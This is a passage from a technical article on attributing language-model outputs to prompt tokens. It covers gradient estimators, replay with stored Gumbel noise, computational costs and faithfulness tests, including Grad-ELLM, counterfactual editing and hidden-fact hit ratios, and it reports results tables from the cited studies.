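| A C | 0.44 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| A D | 0.06 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.25 |
| B C | 0.06 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| B D | 0.44 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Weighted average | | 0 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

Both versions give 0.19, the free-running gradient we calculated earlier for the probability of C. Without the baseline, half the samples contribute nothing, and an estimate with a standard error of 0.02 takes about 220 samples. The baseline reduces this to 66. The average of $r$ is a common choice for $b$, and here it is also the best.

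The noise grows with the length of the output, because every token adds its own gradient term, even tokens that don't affect $r$. A program can drop the terms for tokens written after $r$ is settled, since these average to zero, but it must keep the earlier terms because they carry the token-mediated influence. Noise also tends to inflate gradient norms, because the norm of a noisy average is positive even when the true gradient is zero.

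This estimator is well established in reinforcement learning, where the gradient is with respect to the model's weights and $r$ is a reward. Sequence Salience, Inseq and Captum score one text at a time by default, so anyone applying the estimator to a prompt has to add the sampling and averaging. The estimate is provably right on average, but the proof doesn't establish how many samples a long answer needs. Like any gradient, the estimate may also poorly predict the effect of deleting a sentence.

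### Replaying a run with the same random noise

Averages describe what tends to happen, but a user may want to know what a particular output would have been if the prompt had been different. To find out, we change the prompt and keep the random draws the same. This is possible if the sampler adds random Gumbel noise to each logit and picks the token with the highest total. Once we know the noise, the prompt determines the output, so we can run the model on the changed prompt with the same noise.

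Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, store the state of the random number generator at every step so that they can reuse the same noise after changing a token. In their illustration, a model's answer is that its favourite colour is blue, the colour of the sea. If we change "blue" to "purple" and generate the rest with fresh noise, the continuation is a thank-you to the user for asking. With the original noise, the continuation is that purple is the colour of lavender, so the answer keeps its structure.

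Suppose the model picked A when A had a probability of 0.6 and B had 0.4. If a change to the prompt raises A's probability to 0.7, the model always picks A again with the same noise. If the change lowers it to 0.5, the model still picks A in 83% of cases with the same noise, compared with 50% for a fresh draw. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that replaying the noise always makes the original token more likely than it would otherwise be under the new prompt.

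Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, generate alternative texts without needing the stored noise. At each position, they draw random noise that would have led the model to write the observed token, then use that noise to generate a new text. Many noise values are compatible with the same finished text, so the method gives a range of possible alternatives instead of one.

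Ravfogel and colleagues changed the model instead of the prompt. In one experiment, they edited GPT2-XL to place the Louvre in Rome and regenerated 75 sentences that had placed it in Paris. Only 55% of the new sentences mentioned Rome as the location. Other details changed too. For example, a museum founded "in 1308 by Bernard le Gendre" became one founded "in 1108 by Pope Hadrian". They note that small differences in token choice accumulate quickly. When the same sampling noise is replayed, an inserted word also shifts everything after it, so later noise no longer lines up with the words it originally selected.

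A deeper problem is that the model's probabilities don't determine whether it would pick the same token under a new prompt, given the same noise. Suppose A, B and C have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the model picked B. A new prompt changes the probabilities to 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The chance that the model picks B again with the same noise depends on how the sampler uses randomness. One simple sampler lays the tokens end to end on a line from 0 to 1, each with a length equal to its probability, and picks the one at a random point.

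| Sampler | Chance of B again |
|---|---|
| Random point on a line, order A, B, C | 67% |
| Random point on a line, order A, C, B | 100% |
| Gumbel noise | 91% |

All three samplers give the same probabilities in ordinary use, so comparing generated texts can't distinguish them, however many there are. Both Chatzi and colleagues and Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge this and choose Gumbel noise, partly because it favours alternatives close to the original. If the real sampler used this noise and someone stored it, a replay shows what that program would have written. Otherwise, the answer rests on an assumption about the sampler. *Gumbel Machine* (2026), which generates alternative versions of student writing, uses recovered noise to adjust how similar a new text is to the old one. The resemblance between the two texts is therefore partly a product of the method and doesn't by itself show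 that the prompt mattered little.

### What the methods cost

Suppose a prompt has 200 sentences and a user wants a score for each. The table gives the approximate work for one prompt, using the sample sizes from the studies above where they exist.

| Method | Work | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher-forced gradient | 1 forward and 1 backward pass | Output |
| ContextCite | 32 to 256 forward passes | Output |
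| AT2 | Less than 1 forward pass, after about 64,000 for training | Output |
| MExGen with text similarity | About 2,000 generations | Original output, for comparison only |
| Resampling, 100 outputs per deleted sentence | 20,000 generations | Nothing |
| Expected-outcome gradient, 100 samples | 100 generations, each with a forward and a backward pass | Each sampled output, while differentiating |
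| Replay with the same noise | 200 generations | Random noise |

Generating an answer takes much longer than a forward pass, since a 500-token answer requires 500 steps in sequence. Macar and colleagues say the main limitation of resampling is the amount of computation it needs, and they consider it better suited to later analysis than to monitoring a model in real time.

Even 20,000 generations give fairly rough results. A rate near one half, estimated from 100 outputs, has a standard error of 0.05, and the difference between two such rates has a standard error of 0.07. If none of the 200 sentences had any effect, about ten would still appear to shift the rate by more than 0.14. Halving the error takes four times as many outputs, or 80,000.

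Shared noise can reduce the number of runs needed. Suppose deleting a sentence lowers the rate from 0.5 to 0.4. In the best case, the deletion changes the outcome in only 10% of pairs, the minimum for that drop, and 100 pairs of runs give the difference a standard error of 0.03 instead of the 0.07 expected with independent noise. The reduction will be smaller for long outputs, because the paired texts soon diverge. The expected-outcome gradient also requires fewer runs, because it uses the same samples for every prompt token, but it only estimates the effect of small changes.

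### What resampling loses

Resampling is impractical for measuring the effect of single tokens. Deleting each token of a 3,000-token prompt in turn, and sampling 100 outputs per deletion, would take 300,000 generations, and most single tokens probably change the outcome by less than the sampling error. A researcher can delete whole sentences instead, but then can't tell which word in the sentence mattered.

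Resampling also doesn't explain why a particular run produced its output, which is often what a user wants to know. Suppose a model recommends the quiche in half of its runs and the soup in the other half, and deleting one line from the prompt leaves these rates unchanged. Resampling then assigns that line no effect on the recommendation. But the line might have changed the recommendation from soup to quiche in this particular run, and from quiche to soup in others. Replaying the run without the line but with the same noise could reveal this, subject to the assumption about the sampler.

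## How well do these attributions pass tests of faithfulness?

The usual way to test an attribution is to delete or replace the highest-scoring input tokens and measure how far the probability of the output falls. For example, if removing one method's top 10% of tokens lowers the log-probability by 2.0 and removing another's lowers it by 1.2, the first method counts as more faithful, meaning that its scores better match what the model relies on. Gradient methods often beat random scores on such tests, but sometimes only by a little, and on some tasks not at all.

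Let $S$ be the set of top-scoring tokens and $x_{\setminus S}$ the prompt without them. The test measures

$$\text{drop}(S) = \log p(y \mid x) - \log p(y \mid x_{\setminus S})$$

Researchers usually repeat this for several sizes of $S$ and report the area under the resulting curve. A complementary test keeps only the top-scoring tokens and measures how much of the prediction remains.

The same output $y$ appears in both terms, so the test is itself teacher-forced. It feeds the model the original output after the altered prompt, even if the model would no longer generate it. The deletion tests for Jacobian Scopes and CAGE work this way. An attribution that omits token-mediated influence can score very well because the test omits it too.

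How much this matters depends on which claim the test is meant to support. The claim that the scores track the probability of the fixed output has the most evidence. The stronger claim that they predict what the model will write after someone edits the prompt has some support, mostly from tests with one-word or short answers. There is very little evidence that the scores reveal the mechanism that produced the output.

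### When the output prefix gives the answer away

Suppose a model answers a question with a name of three tokens, and we cut the sentence that contains the name from the prompt. With the original output fixed, the probabilities might change like this:

| Token of the name | Probability, full prompt | Probability, cut prompt | Drop in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | 0.01 | 4.5 |
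| Second | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 |
| Third | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 |

After the cut, the model would hardly ever begin the name. But the test supplies the first token, and the model can then complete the name without the prompt. The first token therefore accounts for the whole drop of $\ln(0.9/0.01) = 4.5$ nats (units of natural logarithm).

The mean drop per token is only 1.5, and it would be 0.45 for a ten-token name with the same pattern, although the whole name becomes 90 times less probable in both cases. Dividing by length doesn't change how methods rank on a single output. But in a benchmark that averages over many outputs, it gives less weight to long outputs whose dependence on the prompt is concentrated in a few tokens.

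The leak is more serious when the test scores a later token. For the third token, the drop is zero, and a teacher-forced gradient would probably give the deleted sentence a score near zero too, so the attribution would pass the test. But in free-running generation, deleting the sentence would reduce the share of outputs containing the full name from 88% to about 1%. A researcher can catch this by scoring the first token separately, or by generating new answers and counting how often the name appears.

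### Grad-ELLM and partial deletion

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, propose both a test and a gradient method, Grad-ELLM. The method works inside the attention layers. An attention layer's output is a weighted sum of value vectors, one for each token it draws on. Grad-ELLM takes the gradient $w$ of the target logit with respect to that output and gives token $i$ the score

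$$\text{score}_i = \max\big(0,\; \lambda_i\,(w \cdot v_i)\big)$$

where $v_i$ is the token's value vector and $\lambda_i$ its weight. With $w = (1, 2)$, $v_i = (0.5, 1)$ and $\lambda_i = 0.4$, the score is 1.0. The method adds these scores over several layers. For $\lambda_i$ it uses similarities rescaled to lie between 0 and 1 instead of the usual softmax weights, which spreads the scores over more tokens. (As with any vector from a deeper layer, the score isn't for that word alone.)

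One test keeps each token's embedding with a probability equal to its attribution score and otherwise replaces it with a vector of zeros. It then compares the model's next-token distributions before and after the replacement. The removal version instead zeroes each embedding with a probability equal to its score, so high-scoring tokens tend to be removed.

An earlier form of this test wrongly favored methods whose scores are higher on average, as Huang and Chan show on film reviews with a Llama model. Random scores are higher on average than plain gradient scores, so the test kept about 80 words of a review when it used random scores and 21 when it used plain gradients. Random scores then got 0.132 on the keeping test and plain gradients 0.087, only because the model received more of the review.

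Huang and Chan correct this by raising each method's scores to a power that makes the expected share of surviving words the same for every method. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 average 0.5, and squaring them lowers the average to 0.36. They repeat the test for shares from 5% to 95%. The table gives the areas averaged over five datasets, three of which require a one-word label and two of which require open-ended text. Higher areas are better.

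| Scores from | Removing, Llama-3.1-8B | Removing, Mistral-7B | Keeping, Llama-3.1-8B | Keeping, Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.779 | 0.499 | 0.427 | 0.365 |
| Plain gradient | 0.878 | 0.490 | 0.500 | 0.467 |
| Gradient times input | 0.878 | 0.493 | 0.504 | 0.467 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.864 | 0.499 | 0.504 | 0.458 |
| Raw attention | 0.768 | 0.507 | 0.493 | 0.461 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.919 | 0.520 | 0.487 | 0.454 |

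The keeping test separates every method in the table from random scores on both models. The removal test provides much weaker evidence. On Mistral, plain gradients and gradient times input do slightly worse than chance, and random scores beat every method on one of the sentiment datasets.

Grad-ELLM has the best average for removal, but its lead is fragile. On Llama, the lead comes entirely from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, where areas run from about 1.6 to 2.4. Without BoolQ, Grad-ELLM falls to fourth. On Mistral, it leads the next method by 0.003. Huang and Chan chose the number of layers for each dataset and model using the same metric, while the other methods mostly ran with default settings. That choice alone could account for such a small lead.

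For open-ended text, the test checks every fifth position of the original output, apparently with the output prefix unchanged. It can therefore skip the first token of a name and check a later one that the model can predict almost without the prompt. The one-word labels avoid this problem because they have no output prefix.

### Prompts unlike anything in training

The areas on BoolQ also point to a more general problem, which is that the model may respond to how unusual a half-blanked passage is as well as to the missing words. The areas are relative to the effect of blanking the entire input. Random scores reach an area of 1.9 on Llama, which means that blanking part of the input moved the prediction almost twice as far as blanking all of it. That is hard to explain as lost information, but a half-blanked passage is also unlike anything in the model's training data.

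Ordinary deletion has the same weakness, because a sentence with its main words removed is not normal text. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, instead mask the highest-scoring 10% of tokens and have a second language model, the editor, fill the gaps with fluent text meant to change the first model's answer. For a positive film review, the editor should produce a negative one that keeps the unmasked words. If the answer doesn't change, they mask another 10%, up to half of the text. An attribution method does well if the answer changes after few replacements.

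The model predicts its label again after each edit, so the original answer isn't held fixed. But each answer is a single label, so the test can't measure whether the scores would predict changes in a longer text.

To check that the edited texts look natural, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh computed how improbable the model under study finds them. They counted a text as abnormal if it was less probable than 99% of the original sentences. For a version of Gemma-2B trained to follow instructions, the following shares of edited film-review sentences were abnormal, with three attribution methods choosing the tokens:

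| Treatment of the top-scoring tokens | Gradient norm | Deletion scores | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace with a token for unknown words | 97.5% | 97.3% | 99.8% |
| Delete | 19.9% | 32.8% | 81.4% |
| Rewrite with a 1.4-billion-parameter editor | 1.4% | 1.6% | 1.7% |
| Rewrite with a 6-billion-parameter editor | 8.3% | 10.9% | 6.4% |

Deleting tokens selected by KernelSHAP, which estimates importance by altering random sets of tokens, produced abnormal text four times as often as deleting tokens selected by gradient norm. A plain deletion test would therefore compare the two methods on texts of very different quality. The treatment of the selected tokens also affected which attribution method ranked first. On the instruction-following model, the rankings agreed well across the three editors but poorly across the other treatments.

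For a version of Gemma fine-tuned on each dataset, hardly any edited text counted as abnormal, whatever the treatment. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh conclude that fine-tuned models are more resilient to corrupted text. The measure may also have stopped working. It relies on the fine-tuned model's own probabilities, and fine-tuning can erase the general knowledge of language a model needs to recognise odd text.

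The next table gives the percentage of tokens the editor had to replace, averaged over the three editors. Lower is better, and texts whose label never changed count as 50%. SST-2 and IMDB contain film reviews, and AG-News contains news stories that the model sorts into four topics.

| Scores from | SST-2, fine-tuned | IMDB, fine-tuned | AG-News, fine-tuned | SST-2, instruction | IMDB, instruction | AG-News, instruction |
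|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 45.0 | 43.2 | 44.7 | 44.6 | 45.8 | 43.1 |
| Gradient norm | 33.5 | 30.6 | 44.0 | 41.2 | 42.8 | 44.5 |
| Gradient times input | 41.0 | 36.3 | 43.3 | 43.2 | 41.6 | 43.4 |
| Integrated gradients | 45.1 | 43.4 | 44.8 | 44.7 | 43.5 | 43.2 |
| Deletion | 35.2 | 33.3 | 42.6 | 41.1 | 43.2 | 43.3 |

The gradient norm clearly identifies useful words when a fine-tuned model judges film reviews. Its advantage shrinks to about three points for the instruction-following model and disappears on news topics. The instruction columns seem more relevant to current chat models, because most people use those without fine-tuning them for one task. However, Gemma-2B is a small and old model.

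Earlier work also found that rankings of attribution methods change with the task and the model. In 2022, Bastings and colleagues published a protocol for testing such methods on text classifiers, which Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh cite for the point that how trustworthy an explanation is depends on the task and the model. A ranking based on film reviews is therefore weak grounds for choosing a method to explain a translation or a legal summary.

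Replacement also tests something slightly different from deletion. The editor is given the target label, so it is more likely to succeed when a gap lets it insert a decisive word. In "The film was, on the whole, fine", the most useful gap is the last word, whether or not the model relied on "fine". Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh acknowledge a related risk, that the editor may exploit shortcuts in the model under study. Fluent replacements address the problem of unnatural input, but they also make the result depend on how good the editor is.

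### No trained input for "nothing here"

The same objection applies to integrated gradients itself, because the method needs a baseline input that represents absent content. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, argue that autoregressive models have no such input. These models are trained on text with a real token at every earlier position, so a vector of zeros or a padding token is an unfamiliar input that they never learned to treat as missing information.

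Because the scores sum to the change in output from the baseline, an arbitrary baseline affects the whole explanation. Suppose the target's log-probability is −0.1 with the real prompt, −12 with zeros and −4 with padding. The scores then sum to 11.9 with the zero baseline and 3.9 with the padding baseline, although neither baseline shows what the model would predict if it simply lacked the prompt's information.

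Madsen and colleagues work at Guide Labs, which builds a different kind of model, a diffusion language model called Steerling-8B. It learns by reconstructing text in which a mask token has replaced some of the words. Because the mask token appears in every kind of context during training, and the model learns to predict text without the hidden words, the token provides a natural baseline.

This is a good argument about the baseline itself, but it doesn't cover the whole path from the mask to the real token. In training, each position has either the mask's embedding or a word's embedding, but integrated gradients also evaluates blends of the two, although Madsen and colleagues describe the path as made of states that occur in training. The four interpretability metrics in their paper all concern the model's internal concepts, so they don't test whether the better baseline makes its input attributions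 more faithful.

The missing baseline might explain why integrated gradients did no better than chance for Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh's fine-tuned models, since they used a baseline of zeros. But they also used only five steps along the path, which may be too few for an accurate average. Repeating the test with more steps and several baselines would help separate the two explanations.

### Finding a hidden fact

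A test can leave the prompt intact if the experimenter already knows where in it the answer is. In *The Fragile Truth of Saliency* (2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues hid one invented fact, such as the password "Yin" for a place called Hagazin, in a long unrelated text and asked the model for it. After checking that the model answered correctly, they kept the output fixed and scored each prompt token's contribution to the answer token.

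The hit ratio is the share of the total score that falls on the system prompt, the sentence with the secret, and the question. The table gives hit ratios for LLaMA-2-7B at two prompt lengths. Its last two columns convert them into the average score of a relevant token divided by the average score of an irrelevant one.

| Scores from | Hit ratio, 1,000 tokens | Hit ratio, 4,000 tokens | Relevant ÷ irrelevant, 1,000 tokens | Relevant ÷ irrelevant, 4,000 tokens |
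|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal scores for all tokens | 7.5% | 1.9% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gradient norm | 11.5% | 2.3% | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Gradient times input | 12.2% | 1.7% | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| AT2 | 21.2% | 6.6% | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| Attention bias optimisation | 41.8% | 18.8% | 8.8 | 12.1 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the existing methods deteriorate badly as the prompt grows, while their own, attention bias optimisation, remains robust. Some of the decline occurs only because longer prompts contain more irrelevant tokens. Their number increases from 925 to 3,925 while the number of relevant tokens stays at about 75, so small scores on the irrelevant tokens add up to a larger share of the total. By the ratio of the average relevant token's score to the average irrelevant token's, AT2 and attention bias optimisation improve with length. The two gradient methods still deteriorate, and at 4,000 tokens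 gradient times input scores the average relevant token slightly lower than the average irrelevant one.

Attention bias optimisation adds an adjustable number $\alpha_i$ to the attention that the model pays to token $i$, before the softmax and in every layer, and searches for the numbers that minimise

$$-\log p_{\alpha}(\text{target}) + \lambda \sum_i \sigma(\alpha_i)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Minimising the first term makes the target more probable, and the second term discourages large values except where they help. The resulting $\alpha_i$ are the scores. The search takes 50 to 200 steps per target, so it is far slower than a single gradient.

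Zhang and colleagues call these scores causal by construction, but they intervene by boosting attention, which more directly shows what could support the target than what did support it. In another experiment, they gave a model three messages with contradictory passwords, and it answered with the first, "Yin". Boosting attention to the second message raised the probability of its password, "Vin", from about 14% to 40% and changed the answer. Tokens that did not determine the original answer can therefore have a large effect when the model attends to them more.

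Even a perfect hit ratio would show only that the scores identify where the information came from, not how the network retrieved it. The assumption that everything else is irrelevant is also a little too strict. The misplaced scores often fell on punctuation and paragraph breaks, and a model might well use a paragraph break to separate the secret from the surrounding text.

Only interventions on the network's internal states could provide evidence about the retrieval itself. The Eiffel Tower experiment by Sarti and colleagues comes closest, because its gradients resembled the results of such interventions on average, but that doesn't validate the scores for a single sentence.

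### New answers after an edit

Some of the same studies also let the model answer again after the prompt changed. For the three datasets with one-word labels, Huang and Chan deleted tokens in steps of 5% and recorded when the label changed. On Llama, the average area was 0.231 for random scores, 0.265 for gradient times input and 0.269 for Grad-ELLM, where higher is better. Value Zeroing, which blanks each token in turn and measures the effect, did best at 0.286, unsurprisingly, since this is nearly the same procedure as the test. On IMDB, plain gradients did worse than random scores.

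Gradient methods did better when Huang and Chan started with the tokens removed and restored the highest-scoring ones first. The original label came back much sooner than with random scores: the average area was 0.144 for gradient times input and 0.213 for random scores (lower is better).

Zhang and colleagues ran a similar test on longer prompts, using multiple-choice questions that require information from several documents. They removed the lowest-scoring tokens and measured how often Qwen3-14B still answered correctly.

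| Scores from | 50% removed | 90% removed | 95% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal scores for all tokens | 45.5% | 3.6% | 0.0% |
| Gradient norm | 79.6% | 41.0% | 10.1% |
| Gradient times input | 79.3% | 41.2% | 9.8% |
| AT2 | 81.2% | 56.0% | 36.2% |
| Attention bias optimisation | 81.7% | 65.1% | 51.2% |

This is fairly strong evidence that gradient scores help to predict a new answer. When they are used to remove half of the prompt, the model still answers almost as many questions correctly as it does with methods that need more computation, although gradient scores do poorly at identifying the most important 5%. The result also limits what can be concluded from the hidden-fact test, because scores that place most of their total on irrelevant text can still rank tokens well enough to show which half of a prompt is dispensable.

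It is much less certain whether such results carry over to long answers. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found only moderate agreement between attributions based on a fixed output's log-probability and those based on newly generated text. Zhang and colleagues generated new text in two further experiments, but left the gradient methods out of them.

One of these experiments replaced the highest-scoring token of a neutral prompt with the word "negative". The share of negative continuations rose from 54% to 90% with attention bias optimisation, and to between 69% and 80% with the other methods. The differences between methods suggest the choice of token matters. But the comparison has no condition that puts "negative" in a random position, so it doesn't show how much of the rise came from the word alone.
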